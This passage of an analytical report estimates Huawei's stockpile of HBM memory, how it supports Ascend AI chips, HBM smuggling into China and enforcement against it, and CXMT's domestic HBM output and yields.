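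The total of 1.5 million agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report on how many Ascends Huawei expected to ship. However, half of that total is the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei reportedly planned to ship, and in September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that the supply of the 950PR was "not very big" (Huawei 2026).

Xu's remarks cast more doubt on the figure of 320,000 950DTs. He said Huawei was still testing the large systems built from this chip and would start large-scale supply at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Huawei had told the same conference that its Ascend 950 systems were already in large-scale commercial use. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* noted that the company did not elaborate, and that the system it displayed in July had 1,024 processors out of a maximum of 8,192.

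A late start would also fit China's limited HBM production. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported on 25 November 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. If Huawei delivered no 950DTs in 2026 and the other estimates were right, the 910C would account for 36 percent of its chips and 47 percent of its computing output. The stockpile may therefore have mattered even more in 2026 than Epoch AI's figures suggest.

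Sources also disagree about the memory in the 950PR. Tom's Hardware describes a Huawei card based on this chip as having 112 GB of HBM, and Huawei itself calls the memory a proprietary form of HBM. The company has not disclosed who makes it, according to TrendForce. Epoch AI infers that it is closer to the low-power memory used in phones, partly because its bandwidth is only 1.6 TB/s. A purported photograph of the chip also appears to show the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

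Whatever the memory is, it is very unlikely to have come from the stockpile. Filling 750,000 chips with 128 GB each would take 6 million of the old 16 GB stacks, more than twice what Huawei had left by Epoch AI's count. Eight of those stacks would also deliver 3.2 TB/s, and Huawei would have had no reason to leave half of that bandwidth unused.

### Why the old memory does not suit Huawei's newer chips

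The 950DT has positions for only four HBM stacks, half as many as the 910C. Epoch AI assumes that the chips shipping in 2026 are the 96 GB version, with a bandwidth of 4 TB/s. Each stack must therefore hold 24 GB and deliver about 1 TB/s.

Four of the stockpiled 16 GB HBM2E stacks would give the 950DT 64 GB of memory, two thirds of the intended capacity, and at most about 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth, less than half of the intended figure. These stacks fall even further short of what the 144 GB version needs, which is 36 GB per stack.

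Reaching 4 TB/s would take nine of the fastest HBM2E stacks, so Huawei would have to design a larger package with more than twice as many memory positions, rather than just add stacks as it had done with the 910C. The Ascend 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, has 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware. Matching that bandwidth with HBM2E would take 21 stacks.

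The old memory stacks still worked well in the 910C, which counts as more H100-equivalents than the 950DT, but the 910C had become harder to make. It needs two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950DT uses two of about 400. TSMC had made many of the larger dies, and Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of them to run out by about mid-2026.

After that, Huawei would depend on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, for the logic dies in its 910Cs. SMIC's process is less mature, and larger dies are more likely to contain defects. Every 910C made with SMIC dies also used factory capacity that could have produced dies for the newer chips. The remaining HBM2E therefore became less useful as the TSMC dies ran out.

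Demand was also moving to the newer chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's 2026 production. That many chips require 640,000 stacks of newer memory, and Huawei cannot supply any of those stacks from the memory bought in 2024.

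Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM, according to an investigation by the technology publication *The Information*, cited by Stan. The report concerns newer memory, so it isn't evidence that the HBM2E had run out. Huawei could be short of newer memory and still have old stacks in storage.

### What the stockpile was worth in computing output

The 1.6 million 910Cs that the whole stockpile could have supplied convert as follows:

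1,600,000 × 0.79 = 1.26 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output for 2026 at 23 million H100-equivalents, so the whole stockpile was equivalent to about 5.5 percent of that output, or 20 days of production. The table also shows the result after packaging losses, and after removing the 20 percent of the stacks that other companies are assumed to have bought.

| | 910Cs | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's 2026 output | Days of Nvidia's output |
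|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stockpile, no losses | 1.6 million | 1.26 million | 5.5% | 20 |
| Whole stockpile, 80 percent yield | 1.3 million | 1.03 million | 4.5% | 16 |
| Huawei's share, 80 percent yield | 1.04 million | 0.82 million | 3.6% | 13 |
| Huawei's estimated output in 2026 | | 0.88 million | 3.8% | 14 |

Even these percentages overstate the stockpile's value. They compare the chips Huawei made from the memory over about two years with Nvidia's production in 2026 alone. H100-equivalents also measure only a chip's theoretical performance, and Huawei's weaker software probably widens the gap in practice.

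Huawei compares somewhat better in memory bandwidth. At 3.2 TB/s each, 1.6 million 910Cs have as much bandwidth as about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026 would have the bandwidth of 300,000 H100s, or 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output. That implies Nvidia's output would equal about 21 million H100s, and the stockpile would supply roughly 7 percent as much bandwidth.

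The stockpile was far more important to Huawei than a comparison with Nvidia's output suggests. It amounted to 1.26 million H100-equivalents, 1.4 times Huawei's expected production in 2026. Chinese-made HBM could support 240,000 950DTs that year, or only about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Even after packaging losses, Huawei's share of the stockpile could support almost seven times as much computing power.

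## HBM that still reaches China after the ban

The December 2024 rule ended direct sales of standalone HBM to China, but foreign HBM still arrives in three ways. Nvidia can lawfully sell some AI chips there that contain HBM. Other companies have allegedly shipped HBM packaged with cheap processors, relying on the rule's exclusion for co-packaged chips. Smugglers bring in banned AI chips, and dealers resell memory taken from old hardware. The amount of memory in each lawful chip is public, but estimates of the other two flows are based on company revenues and unnamed dealers.

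### Memory in Nvidia's H20 and H200

The H20 stays under the US limits on arithmetic performance, but it has 96 GB of HBM3, compared with 80 GB in the common version of the faster H100. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. It contains six 24 GB stacks of HBM3E, and Nvidia makes 141 of the 144 GB available to users.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Stacks per chip | Memory in 100,000 chips |
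|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB of HBM3 | 4.0 TB/s | 6 | 9.6 million GB |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB of HBM3E | 4.8 TB/s | 6 | 14.1 million GB |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB of HBM2E | 3.2 TB/s | 8 | 12.8 million GB |

The US government banned H20 sales to China in 2025 and later that year indicated that it would license them again. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to sell at least its existing inventory, which they estimated at several hundred thousand chips, including a variant with more memory. Sales of 300,000 ordinary H20s would contain 1.8 million stacks of HBM3. Huawei had about 2.8 million stacks of the older HBM2E left at the start of 2026, by Epoch AI's count.

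But that was a forecast, and the Chinese government was pressing the country's large technology companies not to buy the H20. Patel and colleagues thought this policy did not reflect real demand and that Beijing would reverse it once Huawei ran out of HBM.

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so 100,000 H200s would add 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 11 percent of what Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce in all of 2026. They would contain 600,000 stacks of HBM3E. Huawei could use the same number of stacks to make 150,000 Ascend 950DTs, which would provide only about 76,000 H100-equivalents. China therefore gets more computing from each stack of HBM in an imported H200 than from each stack Huawei packages itself.

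### The supply conditions of January 2026

BIS set out the terms for H200 licences in its January 2026 rule. The Business Times' *Memory shortage to hit Nvidia China approvals, US lawmaker says* reports that exporters must certify that approved sales to China won't create a shortage in the US. They must also verify that the sales won't delay deliveries to American buyers of AI chips or take up factory capacity that could fill American orders. Congress had considered similar provisions in 2025, but Nvidia and the White House successfully lobbied to remove them from a defence bill.

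John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House of Representatives' China committee, largely praised the rule. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that week, he argued that scarce memory would limit how many licences BIS could approve, because any HBM3E in a chip bound for China was memory that an American customer could have used. He called the shortage an "immediate challenge" for the new policy and asked Lutnick to explain by 25 January how the shortage would affect approvals.

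An H200 has six stacks of eight DRAM dies, so 100,000 H200s use 4.8 million dies. Nvidia's newer B300 has eight stacks of twelve dies, or 96 in total. As a rough estimate, the same number of dies could supply memory for 50,000 B300s. Selling H200s that Nvidia had already built would displace fewer B300s, since nobody would move that memory to another product.

Nvidia replied that it could fill all approved H200 orders without affecting other products or customers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who had backed the earlier legislation, said that the Commerce Department would not approve any H200 licences for China if it applied the rule in good faith. The conditions could therefore block all these exports or be a formality, depending on how strictly officials check exporters' claims that supplies are sufficient.

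Prices give Moolenaar's argument some support. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Plan ~20% HBM3E Price Hike for 2026* (2025) cites industry sources who said the two companies had raised their HBM3E prices by nearly 20 percent for 2026. DIGITIMES reported that Nvidia's planned H200 sales to China were adding to demand, as were orders from Google and Amazon. Memory makers usually cut the price of one generation as the next approaches, so a rise just before HBM4 was unusual.

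It is unclear how many H200s Nvidia has delivered to China. The December announcement and the January rule made sales possible, but neither is evidence that Nvidia shipped any, and Chinese companies may choose not to buy them even if a licence is granted. Lawful H200 sales could be anything from a very small source of foreign HBM to the largest one remaining.

### The allegations against CoAsia and Faraday

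In April 2025 SemiAnalysis alleged that Samsung's HBM2E was still reaching China despite the ban. According to a passage from its article reposted in SemiWiki's *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?*, CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied the memory to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that helps customers design chips. Faraday allegedly had the memory packaged with a cheap processor and shipped to China, where buyers could recover the HBM. The passage does not give the number of stacks involved.

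Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. Faraday's president, Steve Wang, told the *Taipei Times* that nobody could recover HBM from a package the way SemiAnalysis described. TechRadar does not report a response from CoAsia.

SemiAnalysis considered the shipments technically legal because the processor stayed under the performance limits for AI chips. TechRadar disagrees, pointing out that the exclusion covers only packages whose dominant function is processing. That is hard to claim for a product whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. But BIS has not published a numerical test for dominant function, so an exporter would have some room to argue that the product qualifies.

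The exporter's case would not protect a reseller. Once a buyer removes an HBM stack from its processor, the stack is loose HBM again, and reselling it within China requires a US licence. Supplying it to Huawei would also breach the Entity List restrictions, though both rules are hard to enforce inside China.

By September 2025 Patel and colleagues believed that the CoAsia and Faraday trade had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. They said they had reported the trade privately in late January, before publishing the allegations, and they credited these disclosures with ending it. The revenues are reasonable evidence about those two companies but cannot show whether others had taken over the business, and Patel and colleagues acknowledged that HBM smuggling might continue through other sources. In February 2026 the publication AI Frontiers still described the problem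 as apparently contained, according to TechRadar.

### The report of November 2026

On 2 November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a similar trade spreading among smugglers. Its sources included the head of a chip-design company who orders memory from South Korea and a broker in Shenzhen. The memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix and entered China packaged with low-performance processors. Most of it went to Huawei's customers.

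If the account is right, the trade has changed since the allegations of 2025. It now involves many more dealers and HBM3E, which is two generations newer than the HBM2E that CoAsia allegedly supplied. 서 (2026) reported in *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지* that the smuggler said several others were now using the same channel. The sources also contradict Faraday's claim that the memory cannot be recovered, although they say that attempts often damage it.

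The account relies almost entirely on unnamed people who profit from the trade. TechRadar notes that The Information gave no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. Newspapers and websites in several countries repeated the story within days, but they were summarising The Information's article, so their reports do not confirm it. The 2025 allegations make the account more credible, because SemiAnalysis had described much the same method a year and a half earlier. When TechRadar published its article, neither BIS nor the South Korean government had responded publicly, and Samsung had not commented directly.

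People familiar with Huawei's supply chain told The Information that the company had informed some customers that its next major chip, the Ascend 960DT, would largely use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei cannot lawfully buy that memory, so production of the chip would depend partly on smuggling. The plan could also mean that Huawei did not expect Chinese factories to supply enough HBM when the 960DT goes on sale in early 2027.

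### Banned processors and used memory

HBM also enters China inside AI chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell there. In 2025 Patel and colleagues expected unauthorised resellers to bring in meaningful numbers of H100s and small numbers of B200s. More recently, the security company Lava identified 32 B300s operating in China Telecom's network, according to IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips*. Each B300 has 288 GB of HBM3E in eight stacks, so the 32 chips contain 256 stacks. Nvidia disputed the discovery's significance, noting that tens of millions of its processors operate in approved countries. The find is evidence that some restricted chips are in use in China, but 32 is too few to estimate the total.

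Brokers also sell HBM recovered from old Nvidia processors and surplus stock from manufacturers that cancelled or reduced their projects, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай*, a Russian summary of The Information's article. The summary gives no quantities for either source.

Whether HBM recovered from old processors can be used or sold legally depends on each item's history. A Chinese company that lawfully bought an Nvidia A100 before the 2022 controls may be free to keep using it. But if a dealer removes the HBM and sells it within China, the sale probably needs a US licence, as it would for any other loose stack above the density threshold. Recovery also does not increase the total amount of HBM in China. It moves memory from an old processor to a new one, so China gains only if the old processor was idle or the new one uses the memory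 better.

### A stack of HBM3E for $4,000

According to the Shenzhen broker quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*, a stack of HBM3E that sold for several hundred dollars in China a year earlier now costs about $4,000. At that price, the memory for an AI chip with six to eight stacks would cost $24,000 to $32,000. The figures come from one dealer who benefits when buyers believe memory is scarce, and no published sales records support them.

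On the legitimate market, Samsung was asking about $700 for a stack of HBM4 in early 2026, 20 to 30 percent more than for HBM3E, according to PC Gamer's *And I thought DDR5 prices were bad*. That puts HBM3E at roughly $540 to $580. If the middle of this range includes the 20 percent increase for 2026, HBM3E cost about $470 in 2025. A smuggled stack may therefore have cost little more than a legitimate one in November 2025, but a year later it cost about seven times as much.

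The 20 percent increase added only about $90 to the price of a legitimate stack, while the price in Shenzhen rose by about $3,500, so general inflation in HBM prices would explain less than 3 percent of the rise. The true share is probably higher, because large customers negotiate prices in advance and a buyer without a contract pays more when memory is short. An industry source told the Korean news agency Yonhap that ordinary DRAM had even become more profitable than HBM, so Samsung had little reason to make more HBM. But even if the legitimate price of HBM3E had doubled during 2026 to about $1,120, about $2,900 of the $4,000 Shenzhen price would remain unexplained.

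Part of the remainder covers the dealers' risks and losses. If recovery ruined half of the stacks, a dealer would have to buy two for every one sold, which would cost about $1,120 at the early 2026 price. Several people along the way also take a profit. But these costs existed a year earlier, when the price was only several hundred dollars, so they cannot explain most of the increase unless enforcement had become much stricter or failure rates much higher.

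Demand within China probably changed more. Huawei's old HBM2E does not suit the 950DT and 960DT, so its customers began looking for HBM3E. China had almost no HBM3E of its own, and Nvidia, Google and Amazon were competing for it at the same time.

Huawei also raised the suggested price of its 950DT chip to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, and blamed memory costs and tight supply, according to a TrendForce report cited by TechRadar. At $4,000 each, the chip's four HBM stacks would cost $16,000, or 43 percent of that price. TechRadar puts the share at well over half, but it assumes six to eight stacks.

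The $4,000 price also suggests that the supply of HBM3E fell far short of demand in late 2026. If smugglers had been bringing in enough to satisfy Huawei's customers, competition among the growing number of dealers should have pushed the price down. But the price doesn't show whether smugglers brought in ten thousand stacks a year or half a million.

China's position in the 2025 trade talks is separate evidence that HBM was scarce. Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but, according to Patel and colleagues, did not ask for more access to TSMC or to the lithography machines that print circuits on chips.

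### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled memory

Epoch AI is the only one of these sources to turn the allegations into a quantity. CoAsia and Faraday publish their revenues every month, and some analysts attribute sharp increases to sales of restricted HBM. Epoch AI treats all revenue above a normal baseline as payment for smuggled memory and converts it at an assumed price:

smuggled memory in GB = (revenue − baseline revenue) ÷ $15 per GB

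The model then assigns 80 percent of the memory to Huawei. The amounts of memory and money involved can be calculated from the 150,000 Ascend 910Cs and 80,000 Ascend 950DTs that the model attributes to smuggling, assuming that one in five packages fails for each chip.

| Year | Chips supported | Memory for Huawei | All smuggled memory | Implied extra revenue at $15 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 150,000 Ascend 910Cs | 24 million GB | 30 million GB | $450 million |
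| 2026 | 80,000 Ascend 950DTs | 9.6 million GB | 12 million GB | $180 million |

The 2026 flow would equal 500,000 stacks of 24 GB. The 80,000 chips would provide about 40,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5 percent of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

Epoch AI asks readers to treat the estimate as a scenario because it is so speculative. The most basic problem is that the method would count revenue growth from other causes as smuggling, such as a large lawful order or higher prices for the same number of memory chips, which many distributors could charge in 2026. It could also count the same memory twice. CoAsia allegedly sold memory to Faraday, which resold it, so a single stack would raise both companies' revenue unless the model corrects for this.

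The result also depends heavily on the assumed price. At the legitimate price of about $560 for a 24 GB stack, or $23 per GB, the same $180 million would buy enough memory for about 52,000 950DTs instead of 80,000. At $4,000 a stack, or $167 per GB, it would buy enough for only about 7,000. That last figure is too low, since a distributor near the start of the chain would not receive the final price in Shenzhen. But the $15 per GB behind the 80,000 estimate looks low for 2026.

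The estimate could also be too low. It covers only two companies, whereas The Information describes a trade with many participants, most of whom presumably do not publish monthly accounts. If the trade through CoAsia and Faraday ended in 2025, their revenues would not include sales by the dealers who came after them.

If SemiAnalysis is right that CoAsia supplied HBM2E, rather than the newer memory that Epoch AI assumes, Huawei could have put the smuggled stacks directly into 910Cs. The 2025 figure of 150,000 chips would then depend only on how many stacks were smuggled.

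Epoch AI also tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it. That would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per GB, which Epoch AI considers implausible. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, which is still only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

### Enforcement through December 2026

South Korea has published the most detailed figures. In the first five months of 2026, its customs service uncovered 243 billion won (about $159 million) of unauthorised exports of strategic items, which are goods that need an export licence. It uncovered 198.3 billion won in all of 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Customs agency uncovers $503 mil. worth of trade security violations* (2026). The monthly average almost tripled, from about 17 billion won to 49 billion. The customs service attributed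 its results to closer surveillance, so the increase may reflect better detection as well as more smuggling.

None of these figures is specific to HBM. In the closest case, a company exported 816 AI servers worth 250 billion won without the required licences (이, 2026, *Trade security violations hit record high*). The servers' graphics processors probably contained HBM. This case alone was worth more than the 243 billion won given for all eleven cases involving strategic items or false export declarations, so the customs service must have valued or classified it differently in the two figures.

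South Korea also tightened its rules on 1 September 2026. Exporters of strategic items must now verify the buyer, the final user and the intended use before they apply for a licence, according to *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), a summary by the law firm Yulchon. If these details change after the government grants a licence, the exporter must stop the shipment and consult the authorities. The amendment added advanced computing chips to the control list, but the summary does not mention HBM separately. The amendment leaves each exporter to decide how to check its customers, and checking is difficult when the buyer is a registered chip-design company with a plausible reason to order memory.

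There is less information about Taiwan. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan and Malaysia have increased their efforts against smuggling, but gives no figures for cases, seizures or convictions.

American prosecutors have concentrated on finished AI chips and servers. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a US-based network that smuggled Nvidia chips to China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. On 1 October federal agents arrested the chief executive of Earthmade Computer, a Californian company, over more than $300 million of servers it had allegedly exported illegally.

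These cases involve far more money than Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled HBM, but the two can't be compared directly because a server's price covers processors, networking equipment and other parts as well as memory, and prosecutors have yet to prove the charges. Servers are also easier to trace than HBM because they are large and carry serial numbers.

The threat of an investigation may affect the memory makers more than the smugglers. The US government investigated TSMC in 2024 after its chips turned up in a Huawei product, and Samsung and SK Hynix could face similar scrutiny over their distributors and customers. The smuggler who spoke to The Information expected South Korea and the United States to tighten enforcement, and planned to sell most of his stake in his company in 2027.

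## Chinese-made HBM and the equipment it needs, 2024 to 2026

A stockpile of HBM has to last only until Chinese factories can replace it. If domestic production arrives before the stacks bought in 2024 run out, Huawei can keep making AI chips without interruption, but if it arrives years late, the stockpile will only have postponed the shortage.

Epoch AI estimates that the 910Cs Huawei built in late 2024 and 2025 used up about 98 million GB of HBM. It expects Huawei to get enough Chinese-made HBM in 2026 for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. Assuming the same packaging losses, that is 29 million GB, less than a third of what the 910Cs used. Nearly all of the Chinese-made HBM would have to come from CXMT.

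### What CXMT discloses and what others report

CXMT earned 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Its filings show that about 99 percent of its 2025 revenue came from DDR and LPDDR, the ordinary memory in computers and phones. Wang and colleagues found that the prospectus for its stock-market listing does not mention HBM. CXMT planned to spend 20.5 billion yuan of the proceeds on production lines and DRAM upgrades, and 9 billion on research.

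The omission is only weak evidence that CXMT has no HBM programme, since a company trying to stay off the Entity List has good reason not to advertise one. The July 2026 listing also raised 57.9 billion yuan, almost twice the planned sum, according to ANI's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*. But the omission is consistent with CXMT's commercial incentives, as Wang and colleagues estimate that ordinary DRAM earns the company much higher margins than HBM and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. They assume that the Chinese government will push CXMT to make more HBM anyway.

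Almost everything known about CXMT's HBM comes from analysts and unnamed sources. The oldest generation linked to CXMT is HBM2. Tom's Hardware reports that the company worked on samples with Tongfu, a Chinese packaging company, but Tongfu's own filings mention only the packaging of DRAM and flash memory. CXMT later gave Huawei samples of HBM3. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues believed that CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-die HBM3 reliably and having even more trouble with twelve-die HBM3. They thought it might skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, which customers would want for their 2027 chips.

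*China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, published by The Information at the end of August, reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. It said Alibaba's chip division T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory and planned to use it in commercial products in 2027 if the tests succeeded. ANI noted that none of the three companies had confirmed this.

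In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cited two people familiar with the plans, who said CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E was usable, they said, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. In testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E, and it was likely to cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT had sent customers a standard version and another with changes meant to improve the yield.

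The two reports differ on whether production had already begun in August. The earlier one probably refers to risk production, a trial run before the manufacturer has fully qualified the process. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* uses that term.

CXMT is also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai for at least 17.1 billion yuan. The plant was due by the end of 2026, with capacity for about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a wafer, the plant could package all the HBM that analysts expect CXMT to make then. If it is a stack, a year's output would supply only about 72,000 950DTs after packaging losses.

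### XMC and Huawei's own-brand memory

XMC, a contract chipmaker in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line since February 2024. The line's planned capacity is 3,000 wafers a month, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that it had produced anything. XMC belonged to YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, until July 2026.

Epoch AI nevertheless assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of XMC's output. On those assumptions, XMC provides about 12 percent of Huawei's domestic HBM in 2026. Without XMC's HBM, the estimate of 240,000 950DTs would fall by about 28,000.

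Huawei said in 2025 that it would offer "two proprietary HBMs". It has no memory factory and has not said who makes them. CXMT is the obvious candidate, and Wang and colleagues expect it and Huawei to produce a custom design that does not follow JEDEC's standards and delivers more bandwidth. But Huawei reportedly told customers that the 960DT would largely use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so some of its own-brand memory could contain foreign dies.

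Other Chinese memory makers are further behind. SwaySure, a Shenzhen company that Huawei reportedly backs, is building a DRAM line with a 28-nanometre process. The analyst Jim Handy doubts that such a line could make HBM.

### How a wafer becomes a stack, and who controls the tools

HBM begins as DRAM dies on a silicon wafer. The most advanced memory makers print some circuit layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China cannot buy. CXMT instead uses older machines and repeats the patterning steps to get fine enough lines, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects.

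The manufacturer then etches holes partway through the wafer for the through-silicon vias and fills them with copper. It fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds away most of the silicon from the back, and etches off the last thin layer to expose the ends of the vias. It then cuts the wafer into dies, bonds the dies into stacks, and tests the stacks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the rule that restricted HBM itself, also added two etching tools to the control list. One exposes the vias from the back and corrects for uneven grinding. The other makes the holes for the vias, and the rule defines it as a tool that etches holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, with less than 2 percent variation across the wafer, at more than 7 micrometres a minute. A hole 50 micrometres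 deep and 5 wide just meets the depth condition, and etching it at 7 micrometres a minute would take about seven minutes. A slower tool can make the same hole without meeting the definition, but the factory would process fewer wafers.

The table draws mostly on Epoch AI's list of tools for hybrid bonding, a newer method that joins copper pads directly without solder. HBM production uses most of the same steps. The entry for Hanmi comes from Patel and colleagues.

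| Step | Main toolmakers | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vias | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | On Lam's tools but not Tokyo Electron's |
| Filling the vias | Applied Materials and Lam (US), Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Grinding | DISCO and Accretech (Japan) | Limited |
| Temporary bonding | SUSS MicroTec (Germany), EV Group (Austria) | None |
| Cutting into dies | DISCO, Panasonic (Japan) | None |
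| Bonding with solder bumps | Hanmi (South Korea) | On advanced models |
| Hybrid bonding | Besi (Netherlands), Applied Materials | None |
| Inspection | KLA and Onto (US), Camtek (Israel) | None |

The most important gap in the export controls is in via etching. A Chinese company that cannot buy Lam's machine can buy one from Tokyo Electron, and Patel and colleagues say that CXMT was still getting leading equipment for this step from Japanese suppliers in 2025. They consider the restriction on Hanmi's bonders less important because older machines can do the same work more slowly at little extra cost. They do not say which government imposed that restriction.

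The American control on via etchers is also weaker than the one on HBM. BIS reviews applications to export the etchers case by case if no other restriction applies to the buyer or the use, but it presumes denial for sales of HBM to Chinese companies.

Chinese firms appear to be buying bonding tools while they can, judging by Besi's accounts. China's share of the company's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Some of the tools may be for flash memory or for Huawei's plan to stack logic dies, so the sales are not a measure of HBM capacity. Chinese toolmakers are also developing substitutes, and Naura introduced a hybrid bonder in March 2026.

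### CXMT's tools and its place on US lists

CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024, when it expected the US government to put it on the Entity List, but these did not give it a complete HBM production line. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that CXMT had not yet installed the equipment it needed to convert its ordinary DRAM lines to HBM.

In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration had held off on the expected listing of CXMT, along with more than 100 other companies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*. The Commerce Department reportedly feared raising tensions with China.

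On 12 November Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to deny CXMT access to American technology, according to Reuters' *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market* (2026). The department added seven companies to the Entity List on 23 November, its first additions in over a year. CXMT was not among the seven, which all had links to Megaspeed, a Singapore buyer of Nvidia chips, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*.

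CXMT is on a separate Pentagon list of companies that allegedly assist China's military. The Pentagon added it in January 2025 and kept it there in June 2026, and the company sued in August. The Indian Express' *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* reports CXMT's claim that the Pentagon published a notice of the company's removal in February 2026 and withdrew it the same day.

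The Pentagon list affects what the US military can buy but does little to stop American companies from selling to CXMT (고, *美 공화당 중진 "中 창신메모리 제재해야"…삼성·SK하이닉스 경쟁사에 칼 겨누나*). If CXMT were added to the Entity List, sellers would need licences to supply it with many American goods that they can now sell to it freely, probably including the inspection tools in the table.

### Where CXMT loses its output

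Wang and colleagues divide CXMT's losses into two stages. They estimate that only 35 percent of the DRAM dies on its HBM3 wafers work well enough to use. The dies are larger than those for ordinary memory, so each is more likely to contain a defect, and they have to meet stricter performance requirements. Of the eight-die stacks assembled from working dies, about 70 percent pass. The overall yield is the product of the two:

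0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245, or about 25 percent

Stacking losses come from cracked dies, warping, heat stress and faulty bonds. They increase with height because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If 70 percent of eight-die stacks pass and every layer carries the same risk, each layer succeeds about 95.6 percent of the time. At that rate, 59 percent of twelve-die stacks would pass, and the overall yield would fall to about 20 percent. Taller stacks also need thinner dies, so the drop is probably larger.

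The 25 percent estimate for HBM3 is in the middle of the range Reuters' sources later gave for HBM3E. If both are right, CXMT moved to a harder product without a large drop in yield, but the sources may have counted losses differently.

### From wafers to AI chips

Forecasts usually start with wafer numbers and use a few assumptions to estimate the number of finished chips. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI adopts these figures and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished AI chip, so most of the 2026 increase comes too late for that year's chips. Because of the gradual increase and the delay, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is a quarter of what 30,000 wafers a month would supply over a full year.

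The calculation below combines those assumptions with the estimated yields. It also assumes a die area of 121 square millimetres, the typical size of an HBM3 stack, so about 520 dies fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Working dies per wafer | 520 × 35% | 182 |
| Working stacks per wafer | 182 ÷ 8 × 70% | 16 |
| CXMT wafers in time for 2026 chips | 30,000 × 12 ÷ 4 | 90,000 |
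| CXMT stacks | 90,000 × 16 | 1.44 million |
| XMC stacks | One tenth of CXMT's | 0.14 million |
| Huawei's supply | 75% of CXMT's and all of XMC's | 1.22 million |
| Ascend 950DTs | 1.22 million ÷ 4 × 80% | about 245,000 |

This is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but the match is partly luck because the number of dies per wafer is approximate. At SK Hynix's reported yield of 70 percent, a wafer would produce about 45 stacks instead of 16, and the same wafers would be enough for almost 700,000 chips.

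In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. The total of about 1.6 million Chinese stacks is also not far below that forecast. Huawei can now make more chips from the same number of stacks, because the 950DT uses four stacks and the 910C uses eight, but each 950DT has less computing power.

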